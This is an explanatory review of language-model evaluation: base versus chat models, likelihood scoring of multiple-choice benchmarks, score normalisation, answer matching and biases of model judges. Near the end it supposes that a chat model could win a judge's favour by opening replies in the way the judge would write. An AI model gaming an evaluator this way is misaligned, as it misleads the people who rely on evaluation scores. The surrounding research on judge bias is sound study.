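The small model contributed about 10% of the tokens. Across 11 benchmarks, this raised the Llama 2 70B base model's average score from 33.8 to 57.9, slightly above its chat version's 56.7. Gemma 2 27B rose from 12.4 to 70.3, compared with 74.4 for its chat version. Yang and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama 3 and found that a few early words from the small model also sharply reduced the base model's branching factor.

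These experiments show that a base model can do much of what its chat version does, but they also make it harder to separate style from content. In an example from Fei and colleagues, the model had to work out how many of 43 students were not called back after basketball trials if 26 were. The base model answered 21. With the nudges "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", it worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 17. The phrase "So, let's" helped change the answer even though it contains no information about the problem.

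### What happens when common words are forbidden

If a model's style were separate from its knowledge, small restrictions on style should leave the content of its answers intact. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models 40 requests for explanations, advice and analysis, with and without an instruction to avoid something, such as commas, the word "the", bullet points, or linking words like "however" and "therefore". GPT-4o then compared the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side and rated how thoroughly each covered the subject, from 1 to 10.

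| | Base, unrestricted | Base, restricted | Chat, unrestricted | Chat, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.0 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.8 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 4.7 |

Across seven chat models and different judges, the loss ranged from 14% to 48%. Ten human raters found similar losses in the three chat models in the table. A sample of the restricted answers kept only half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones, so they lost content as well as words. An instruction to skip openings such as "Certainly!" cut the average length of Qwen's answers from 448 words to 113 and lowered their rating by 40%.

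The base models changed much less, but they also started from lower scores. The restricted chat versions of Llama and Mistral still scored higher than their unrestricted base models, but Qwen's restricted chat version scored well below its base model.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call this a failure of planning, not of ability. When Llama answered freely and then rewrote its answer under the restriction, it kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it had to follow the restriction from the start. However, the rewrite request also told the model to stay comprehensive, which the original instruction did not. Some of the loss may therefore come from models treating an unusual restriction as a request for a short, plain answer.

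This seems to conflict with Kim and No's finding that unusual first tokens barely affect accuracy in mathematics, but they changed the opening without telling the model to avoid anything, and checked only the final answer. In the forbidden-word experiment, the prompt included the words to avoid, and raters judged how much the whole response covered. In that setting, a simple statistical model could predict much of the variation in response length from the chat model's internal state before it had written any tokens. The same method failed on base models. Chat training seems to have linked the amount of content in a response to its form.

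### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers changes the probabilities differently. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (*The Imitation Game*, 2026) trained models on reasoning problems with instruction tuning or GRPO, and applied Lin and colleagues' ranking method to both. The table shows where the trained model's tokens ranked in the model it started from, with Llama 2 for comparison.

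| Training | Ranked first | Second or third | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to its chat version | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Instruction tuning on reasoning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After instruction tuning, the shifted tokens included many words from task descriptions, such as "requested" and "allowed". After GRPO, they were more often words for calculation, such as "count", "sum" and "operation". GRPO shifted far fewer tokens and brought larger average gains in most of the comparisons.

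Changes at a small number of token positions can matter a great deal. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the Qwen2.5-32B base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning. The next-token distribution was almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. The team then let one model write and took tokens from the other only where their distributions clearly differed.

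The base model solved about 8% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. When an average of 38 tokens per response were substituted from the more lightly changed version, it solved more than 25%, matching that version's own score. Substituting 29 tokens from the base model into the trained version's responses was enough to lower its score to about 8%. The substituted tokens usually looked reasonable to a reader.

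Even where the two models' distributions clearly differed, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. The ranking method would therefore class most of these decisive tokens as unshifted or marginal. It measures how much of the wording the base model ranks low, which is a poor guide to how much the training has changed the answers.

Chat training can also affect answers where style plays almost no part. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six base models and their chat-trained versions on whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and whether statements containing a negation were true. On average, chat training made the authorship judgments worse, but it improved the truth judgments in several models whose base versions had done poorly. For both tasks, the base models' internal states already contained the relevant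 information. This fits the claim that the knowledge comes from pretraining, but chat training still changed some models' answers to factual questions as well as their style.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame part of the dispute on vague terms such as "knowledge" and "format". They propose to measure how much information someone must add to a model to make it perform a task well. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity is

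C(T, δ | θ) = min {length of P : score of P on T, using θ, ≥ δ}

Here P is any program that can use the model. It might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small change to the weights. The length of the shortest program is impossible to compute exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs that work. For some tasks, a program of only 151 kilobytes was enough. Getting the best scores from a base model often required programs that were megabytes or gigabytes long. After post-training, much shorter programs reached the same scores.

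In this form, the hypothesis is that pretraining makes many hard tasks easy to unlock, which the nudging and token-swapping results support. Under this hypothesis, the unlocking can change more than style. It can also greatly change the probabilities of particular responses, because a short program can redirect a model completely.

### What this means for reading the first token

Many tests take a model's answer from the next-token distribution immediately after the question. The next token usually begins the answer for a base model with a prompt ending in "A:", but for a chat model it usually begins a sentence. Training has concentrated the chat model's distribution most at that first token.

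Suppose a tester asks a chat model for the capital of Australia. As the first word of its answer, the model gives "The" a probability of 0.97, "Canberra" 0.002 and "Sydney" 0.0005, and after "The" it always goes on to name Canberra. If the tester looks only at the two cities and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, the result is 80% for Canberra and 20% for Sydney. Those figures describe only the rare answers that begin with one of the two names, while at least 97% of all the model's written answers say Canberra.

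The total probability of the permitted answers, here 0.0025, is called the option mass. Ansari found a much smaller option mass, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, for the numbers Qwen3-0.6B could choose from. This is because, with its default template, the model starts nearly every response with a special token that opens a block of reasoning. Differences between such tiny probabilities are not a sound basis for judging the model's answer.

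Testers can use a prefill such as "Answer: " to measure probabilities at a point where the answer should come next. But the prefill changes the context, and sometimes the answer too. When asked for a number from 1 to 30 with its reasoning switched off, the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 12 without a prefill (probability 0.807) and 15 with one (0.993). Gemma 3 4B favoured 17 either way. A tester who measures only the prefilled response can't tell whether the prefill changed the answer.

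## How are models scored by likelihood?

Most likelihood tests use multiple-choice questions. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, gives the example of a school science question about whether Earth's core is made mainly of basalt, iron, magma or quartz. A tester can get a model's answer from its probabilities in three ways, which differ in whether the prompt lists the options and in which strings the tester scores.

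| Method | Prompt | Strings scored |
|---|---|---|
| Label scoring | Question, lettered options, "Answer:" | "A", "B", "C", "D" |
| Sequence scoring, options shown | Question, options, "Answer:" | "basalt", "iron", "magma", "quartz" |
| Sequence scoring, options hidden (cloze) | Question, "Answer:" | "basalt", "iron", "magma", "quartz" |

Testers can also do without questions and measure how well a model predicts a fixed piece of text.

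### Scoring the letter

Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues (2025), in *PalmX 2025*, a contest on knowledge of Arabic and Islamic culture, set out label scoring step by step. The tester gives the model the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:", then computes the log-likelihood of each letter as the continuation. The letter with the highest log-likelihood counts as the model's answer. To turn the scores s into probabilities that add up to 1, the tester applies the softmax function, which leaves their order unchanged:

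P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A letter is normally one token, so a single pass through the model scores every option. Alwajih and colleagues score the letter alone so that the length of an answer can't affect the result.

Small details of the prompt still matter. Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before each letter in the list, so that the "B" beside "iron" is the same token as the "B" after "Answer:".

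Label scoring works only if the model can connect a letter with the option beside it, and many small models can't. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 on HaluEval, where the model must choose between a correct answer and a made-up one. The model scored 97.5% when the correct answer was always listed first and 0.5% when it was always listed second. The average is 49%, about what guessing would give, and the model's cloze score was 47.6%.

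### Scoring the whole answer

In cloze scoring, the tester appends each answer to the question separately and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Four options normally take four passes through the model. The options never appear together in the prompt, so their order has no effect. According to Gu and colleagues, testers adopted this format for GPT-3, which did much better with it than with lettered options. But the format doesn't work for an option such as "none of the above", which makes no sense without the list.

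Sequence scoring with the options shown lets the model compare the options without having to link them to letters. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this compromise the hybrid formulation.

A model can improve at one of these tasks without improving at another. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) describes very small models tuned to write the correct answer label in a chat template. The same tuned models were consistently less accurate when they ranked the full answers by log-probability.

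### Adjusting for length

Full answers differ in length, and each extra token lowers the log-likelihood. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* lists the usual remedies. If ℓ is the log-likelihood of an answer a after the prompt x, the tester can rank the answers by any of these scores:

- the sum, ℓ
- the mean per token, ℓ / (number of tokens in a)
- the mean per byte, ℓ / (number of bytes in a)
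- the gain over the prior, ℓ − log p(a), where p(a) is the answer's probability without the question

A byte is a unit of computer storage. A plain English letter takes up one byte, so testers working in English often count characters instead of bytes.

Suppose the question is what plants need sunlight for, and the options are "photosynthesis" and "to keep warm". Suppose also that "photosynthesis" is one token with a log-probability of −2.0, and "to keep warm" is three tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9.

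| Score | photosynthesis | to keep warm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2.0 | −2.7 | photosynthesis |
| Mean per token | −2.0 | −0.9 | to keep warm |
| Mean per character | −0.14 | −0.23 | photosynthesis |

Here the wrong answer has the highest mean per token. In the earlier example about Australia, using the mean moved the correct answer, "the city of Canberra", ahead of "Sydney". A phrase often has a high mean because its later tokens are easy to predict from its earlier ones, whether or not the phrase answers the question.

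EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program that runs many benchmarks in a uniform way. The harness reports accuracy as "acc" when it picks the answer with the highest total log-likelihood, and as "acc_norm" when it picks the answer with the highest mean per byte. EleutherAI leaves out the mean per token because two models could assign the same log-likelihood to every string and still get different scores if they split text into tokens differently. OpenAI used the mean per token for most of its GPT-3 tests. In the experiments in *Punching Above Their Weight*, the mean per character often worked better on two common benchmarks, HellaSwag and PIQA, but some of the tuned models did better with the mean per token.

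### Synonyms and rare phrases

Adjusting for length doesn't stop the correct option, "Whirlpool bath", from losing probability to "Bathtub", which isn't listed. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. It puts rare phrases and answers with many common synonyms at a disadvantage.

Their remedy is to score each option by how much the question raises its log-likelihood. This gain over the prior is also called pointwise mutual information (PMI). Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a log-likelihood of −9 after the question and −16 without it, while "puddle" has −7 and −10. Summed log-likelihood favours "puddle", but PMI favours "whirlpool bath" because the question raises its log-likelihood by 7 and that of "puddle" by only 3.

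The prior is hard to estimate without context, because language models don't learn to produce isolated fragments of documents. Holtzman and colleagues found that such estimates varied wildly, so they keep a short piece of the prompt that shows what kind of text should follow. When the task is to complete "The bar closed because", for example, they compute the prior with only the word "because" as context.

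They compared the rules on more than a dozen datasets. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on three of them.

| Dataset | Sum | Mean per token | Gain over prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

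Each rule comes first once. The gain over the prior did best on most of the datasets, but it may not on a new one.

Holtzman and colleagues also ranked the options by the prior alone, without giving the model the question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 62.2% this way and 58.5% when given the passage and the question. The higher score shows only that the word with the higher prior happened to be the more common correct answer.

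Surface form competition disappears if the scored string stays the same and only the context changes. In WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a blank in a sentence refers to, the tester fills the blank with each candidate in turn and scores the same words after it. Gu and colleagues point out that adjusting for length and prior probability makes no difference there.

### When the options hold little probability

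In symbols, the option mass is

M = Σᵢ p(aᵢ | x)

Applying softmax to the log-likelihoods divides each option's probability by M, the sum of the options' probabilities. The result is the probability of an option *given that* the model produces one of the listed strings. How much this reveals about the model's actual responses depends on M.

Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.80 and all four letters together 0.95. A's share of the four letters' total is then 0.80/0.95, or 84%. If a response that opens with a letter always chooses that option, then at least 80% of responses choose A. At most 85% do, because the 5% that open some other way could give any answer. In the earlier chat-model example, Canberra had a similar share, 80%, but the option mass was only 0.0025. Based on those probabilities alone, anywhere from 0.2% to 99.95% of responses could name Canberra.

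Accuracy can hide this problem. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example in which the correct letter ranks highest of the four, but the most likely token overall is "Zygote". Label scoring marks the answer correct, although a tester who let the model write one token would mark it wrong.

Worked examples in the prompt usually fix low option mass in base models. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* reports that the option mass came close to 100% for every model tested once the prompt listed the options and included one solved question in the same format. The paper also reports that a higher option mass didn't always lead to more correct answers.

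Cloze scoring has no such fix, because the full text of an answer is one of a vast number of possible continuations and normally has a low probability. The ranking of the options may still be useful, but the shares from the softmax don't measure the model's confidence in its answers.

### One benchmark, three scores

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of four-option questions on 57 subjects. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public leaderboard noticed that the LLaMA models scored much lower on it than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face found three programs in use for the same questions. The prompts differed slightly, for instance in whether the word "Choices:" preceded the options. The larger difference was in what the programs scored:

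- The benchmark's original code compared the probabilities of the four letters.
- HELM, a testing program from Stanford University, had the model write its answer and checked for the correct letter.
- The EleutherAI harness compared the log-likelihoods of the full answers, each made up of the letter and the option's text.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
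| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B ranked first under the harness and third under the other two scoring methods. Falcon-7B scored close to the chance level of 25% when it had to pick a letter, but slightly ahead of LLaMA-7B under the harness. Scoring the answer's text as well as its letter seems to have helped models that were poor at picking letters and hurt those that were better at it.

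Scores from the original code and HELM differed by less than three percentage points for all eight models tested, although one used probabilities and the other used generated text. All three programs put five solved questions in the prompt, which makes a base model very likely to continue with a letter. Chat models often answer in sentences, and the two methods agree less for them.

EleutherAI then updated its harness with a new version of MMLU that matched the original. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) continued to score the letter each model wrote, and gave every model the same five solved questions for each subject.

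### What OLMES standardised

As with MMLU, published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, differed between sources. Gu and colleagues collected these scores. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B were almost level, at 59.4% and 60.2%, but Meta reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources used 25 solved examples, but the leaderboard used cloze scoring, while Meta scored the answer letters.

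OLMES fixes these choices for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It specifies the exact prompt wording and five hand-picked solved examples, with the correct answers spread evenly across the answer letters. If a benchmark has more than 1,500 questions, the tester normally uses a fixed sample of 1,000, but for MMLU the tester uses all the questions.

For cloze scoring, OLMES also specifies an adjustment for each benchmark. It uses the gain over the prior where answers are often unusual phrases, as in ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, and the mean per character for most of the others. BoolQ gets no adjustment because its only answers are "yes" and "no", which are single tokens. Dividing by characters would favour "yes" because it has one more letter. Gu and colleagues tried four adjustments on 15 base models, and their choice for each benchmark scored on average within about one percentage point of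 the best adjustment for each model.

The choice between letter scoring and cloze scoring depends on the model. During the training of OLMo-7B-0424, letter scoring on MMLU gave chance-level results until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens. Cloze scores were already above chance by then, but they levelled off later while letter scores kept rising. Cloze scoring can greatly understate a strong model's ability. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 69.0% on ARC-Challenge with cloze scoring and 93.7% with letter scoring.

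OLMES therefore tests every model both ways and keeps the higher score. This suits models of very different strengths, but a comparison can then mix two kinds of test. For example, on ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 7B gets 54.2% from cloze scoring and Llama 2 13B gets 67.3% from answer letters, a gap of 13 points. On the leaderboard, where both had cloze scores, the gap was about 6 points.

A shared standard makes scores comparable, but it doesn't establish which scoring rule is right. Abbas and colleagues studied quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They compared the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 at 16 bits and at 4 bits on the same 2,000 HaluEval questions. Quantization could appear to help, harm or do nothing, depending on the scoring rule. At 4 bits, accuracy was 9.8 points higher by the mean cloze score and 0.8 points higher by the sum, an insignificant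 difference. With label scoring, it was 13.6 points lower in the benchmark's original order and 7.3 points lower when they averaged over both orders.

Across eight small models, the changes measured by cloze scoring and by label scoring correlated at only 0.10, whereas random noise alone would have limited the correlation to about 0.77. Rotating the options through every position hardly improved the agreement, so a preference for certain positions can't explain all of the disagreement.

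### Loss on a reference text

A tester can also choose a text and measure the model's loss on it, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. To compare models with different vocabularies, researchers often divide by bytes instead of tokens:

bits per byte = −Σₜ log₂ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / (number of bytes in the text)

The logarithm to base 2 gives the result in bits. *Parameter Golf* (2026) describes a contest that ranks small models by this measure. Its baseline model has a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens that cover about 2.4 bytes each, and it scored 1.2244 bits per byte, which corresponds to a perplexity of 7.7. A model with 8,192 tokens of about 3.7 bytes each that predicted the text equally well would have a perplexity of 23, because it makes fewer but harder predictions.

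Bits per byte puts models on the same scale, but a difference between two models may be partly due to their tokenizers. The measure is the number of tokens the tokenizer produces per byte multiplied by the number of bits the model needs per token, and both depend on the tokenizer. For this reason, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes some researchers' claim that bits per byte is independent of the tokenizer.

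Reference texts also allow comparisons across a large number of models. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, computed the log-likelihoods of 10,000 short texts under 1,018 models. For two models i and j, they estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence from how much the gap between their log-likelihoods varies from text to text:

2 KL(pᵢ, pⱼ) ≈ Var(log pᵢ(x) − log pⱼ(x))

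By this estimate, the DeepSeek 7B base model was closer to another DeepSeek base model with 16 billion parameters (0.194 bits per byte) than to its own chat version (0.364 bits per byte). The texts came from a standard pretraining collection, so the result describes how the models predict ordinary documents, not how they reply to users.

### Tracking a model during training

Likelihood scoring suits base models because the model doesn't have to follow instructions or produce a particular format (NVIDIA, *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities*). Evaluators also have no text to interpret. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple choice and the EleutherAI harness for 1,500 new questions on graduate mathematics, partly to avoid disputes over whether a free-form answer is equivalent to the correct one.

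Likelihood scoring involves no random sampling, so repeating a test normally gives the same result. Results can differ if the hardware or the grouping of questions changes. With one common 8-bit quantization method, Abbas and colleagues changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of answers just by regrouping the questions that the computer processed together. At 16 bits, regrouping changed at most 0.6% of answers.

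Likelihood scoring takes little compute, which matters most to developers who test a model repeatedly as it trains. Scoring one known answer takes one pass through the model and scoring K options takes K passes, but writing an answer takes one pass per token. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, turned four kinds of written test into likelihood tests, which cut the evaluation time by a factor of more than 35 on average. They took the wrong options from other questions or had a language model write plausible ones.

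They then checked whether the likelihood scores tracked the scores on written answers over the training of eight base models. For multiple-choice versions, the average correlation ranged from 0.71 on school mathematics to 0.87 on factual questions and reading. The log-likelihood of the correct answer alone was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.81 for mathematics, 0.19 for reading and −0.58 for factual questions. It doesn't account for the wrong answers, so it can fall even while the correct answer becomes more likely relative to them.

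Other researchers nevertheless favour measures based on the correct answer alone, because these measures change smoothly. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calculates the ratio of the differences between models to the random fluctuations in their scores. Replacing the usual score with the bits per byte of the correct answer raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming benchmark MBPP. Small models can solve very few of these problems, so their accuracy stays near zero even as their predictions of the solution improve.

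Qian and colleagues studied how best to use small trial models to choose training data. They tested saved copies from the training runs of 26 models on tasks in four languages. Each model had 2 billion parameters, and the models differed only in their training text. They thought a good scoring method should show steady progress, give results clearly different from chance and rank the models consistently. By these criteria, the probability of the correct answer won 93% of its comparisons with other measures, and accuracy won 6%. Cloze scoring won 76%, and label scoring won 20%. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probability of the correct answer still led accuracy, but only by 63% to 37%.

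The choice of scoring setup can affect which data a developer buys or collects. Two plausible setups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. The model trained on a web collection called MADLAD-400 came first with cloze scoring and accuracy, and last with label scoring and answer probability. The setups also differed in how they adjusted and combined the scores. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria don't prove that a method measures what matters. Hangya and colleagues found a negative correlation on factual questions, which is a reason to check a smooth likelihood curve against written answers occasionally.

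### Which interfaces return the probabilities?

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can compute all of these scores. A tester who uses a model through a commercial interface depends on what the company returns. For sequence scoring, the EleutherAI harness sends the question and a candidate answer as one text, and the server must return that text with the log-probability of every token. According to NVIDIA, this requires a completions interface, which continues raw text, rather than a chat interface. The tester also needs the tokenizer to find where the answer begins.

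Some commercial models return limited probability information, and others return none. *CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical understanding, uses sentence probabilities for open models. The researchers couldn't access GPT-5's probabilities directly, so they asked it in a prompt which sentence was more likely.

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, got probabilities from GPT-5.1 and three GPT-5.4 models, but only for the five most likely tokens at each position. This can be enough when the answers are letters or short numbers. Where a model wrote 23 as two tokens, they multiplied the probability of "2" by that of "3" given "2", and they counted a lone "2" only if the response ended there. If an option is missing from the top five, its probability is unknown but can't exceed that of the fifth token. They therefore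 added up the probabilities of the valid answers they could see and excluded any case with a total below 0.90 from analyses that needed the full distribution.

They also turned off the GPT models' reasoning, because text that a model writes before its answer changes the answer's probabilities. Their measurements therefore apply to the models when answering immediately, and a user who leaves reasoning on may get different answers.

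## How are chat models judged on what they write?

To score a written response, a tester can use a program to find or check the answer in it, have a second model compare the answer with a known solution, or ask a model or a person how good the response is. Programs are cheap to run and consistent, but they work only when answers have a predictable form. Models and people can assess almost any response, but its tone, layout or wording can bias their judgments.

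### Finding the answer in the text

If the tester needs only a letter or a number, a program can search the response for a pattern, such as a letter after "The answer is". The search fails if the model writes "Iron, so B", and it may return the wrong letter if the model discusses option A before settling on B. Testers therefore often tell the model where to put its answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) let models reason freely but asked for the final answer between two tags, and graded only the text between them. If a tester marks untagged answers wrong, the score also depends on whether the model follows the format.

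Some researchers instead train a classifier to identify which option a response gives, using its full text. A classifier can handle freely worded answers, but it needs hand-labelled examples and makes its own mistakes.

### Checks that a program can make

Testers can use the same kinds of checks that supply rewards in reinforcement learning, but each kind can misjudge an answer. A mathematics checker can treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number, but it may mark a correct answer wrong if the notation is unusual. Test cases for code miss errors they don't trigger. If the user asks for fewer than 100 words without commas, a few lines of code can check both requirements, but they would also pass nonsense that met them.

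Rules are less reliable when the same output can be good or bad depending on its purpose. The website Arena ranks AI agents partly by how often their commands to a computer fail. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), its rules sometimes counted correct tests and empty search results as failures, and missed errors that other commands had hidden. In October 2026 Arena replaced the rules with a model that judges each command by its purpose and outcome.

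### Matching a free answer to a reference

Multiple choice avoids having to interpret free text, but it also gives the model the right answer along with some wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options. In one question about the entropy of a gas, the correct option was the only one without a unit.

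In answer matching, the model being tested sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, that answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two match. The matcher doesn't have to solve the problem. Chandak and colleagues told the matcher to accept paraphrases, extra detail and numbers within 1% of the reference.

They measured how well each method agreed with a trusted grading using Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

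π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)²

Pₒ is the share of responses on which two gradings agree, and m is the average of the shares that each marks correct. π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that marks every response correct agrees with the true grades on 70% of responses, but its π is −0.18.

The first test used answers by Qwen2.5-7B to the hardest questions in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. A rule-based program supplied the trusted grading.

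| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek V3 without the reference | 0.72 |
| Accepting or rejecting each option separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

The matchers and the judge graded the same written answers, so their scores measure grading errors. The last three methods gave Qwen2.5-7B a different task, and their low scores show that success on that task is a poor guide to which questions it can answer in its own words. When the multiple-choice and written results disagreed, 85% of the time the model had picked the right option but written a wrong answer without the options. Cloze scoring also did not let the model reason before answering, which may be why its results were almost unrelated to the written answers.

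Two evaluation methods can give similar average accuracy but disagree on individual questions. Qwen2.5-7B's estimated accuracy was about 50% when it accepted or rejected each option separately, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which questions it got right.

For questions with answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers graded about 800 responses each to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The responses came from four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Judges without a reference agreed less with the human grader, and multiple choice agreed least. More than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

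The human graders also graded against the reference answer, so the comparison somewhat favours matching. It covers only the 493 and 126 questions that both graders thought were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer. This filtering removed many questions in law, history and psychology. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague answer or a list of answers.

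The choice of method affects how models rank. Several commercial chat models ranked higher with answer matching than with multiple choice, while some open-weight models fell. Answer matching cost no more overall than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options. Newer benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam already use answer matching.

### A model as judge

A poem or a piece of advice has no reference answer, so a tester can ask a judge model to rate each response by itself or to choose the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made this method popular and also described its weaknesses. One is that a judge may change its verdict when the two responses swap places. GPT-4 was the only judge whose verdicts stayed consistent in more than 60% of cases.

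The order of the answers affects recent judges much less than older ones. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, counted how many verdicts changed when they swapped the answers, then subtracted the number that changed when they repeated the same request. The difference was 37 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 in 100 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

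*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no order bias, even in GPT-4o, but it used pairs of identical responses and let the judge call a tie. A judge can easily call two identical responses a tie, yet still change its verdict on two different responses when their order changes.

Soumik also tested five judges on pairs of responses with much the same content but a different layout or length. The table shows how often each judge chose the first kind minus how often it chose the second, so 0 means no preference and 1 means it always chose the first. Markdown is a simple way to add headings, bold type and lists.

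| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

A preference for formatted text isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may be easier to read. But two people who read 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

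Not every judge prefers longer responses. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one, and Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges marked down a good response when it was padded. An emotional tone could also change the verdict. On questions with a definite answer, the padding and emotional rewriting cut the 2026 judges' accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. Some of this drop may be justified, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the changes and may have made the better response less clear.

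### Likelihood inside the judge

Judges can also prefer their own writing. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had eight models judge pairs of responses that people had already compared, and measured

bias = P(judge agrees with people | people prefer the judge's response) − P(judge agrees with people | people prefer the other response)

As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's response and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference between these rates gives a bias of 0.52. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's response began by explaining that a language model can't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's went straight to the list. People preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo's response, but GPT-4 chose its own.

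But people preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs. If its responses were usually better and some votes against them were mistakes, the same formula would show a bias even in a perfect judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) warns that other measures also fail to separate self-preference from quality, and proposes subtracting a trusted judgment of each response from the judge's score.

Wataoka and colleagues then examined perplexity as a possible cause of self-preference. They could compute it for open-weight judges but not for GPT-4. Most of these judges favoured the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one with the higher probability under that judge, and did so more strongly than people. For most judges, having written the response made little difference to this preference. Models tend to assign high probability to their own text, so a general preference for likely text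 could look like self-preference.

These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and the study shows a correlation, which doesn't establish that low perplexity caused the verdicts. But if the effect is real, likelihood still affects the results when models write their own answers, except that it is now the judge's likelihood instead of the tested model's. A chat model could then gain an advantage by opening its replies the way the judge would.

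Some recent judges return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing anything. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these "typed decision models". They cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges that write, but all eight showed an order bias, of up to 24 verdicts in 100.

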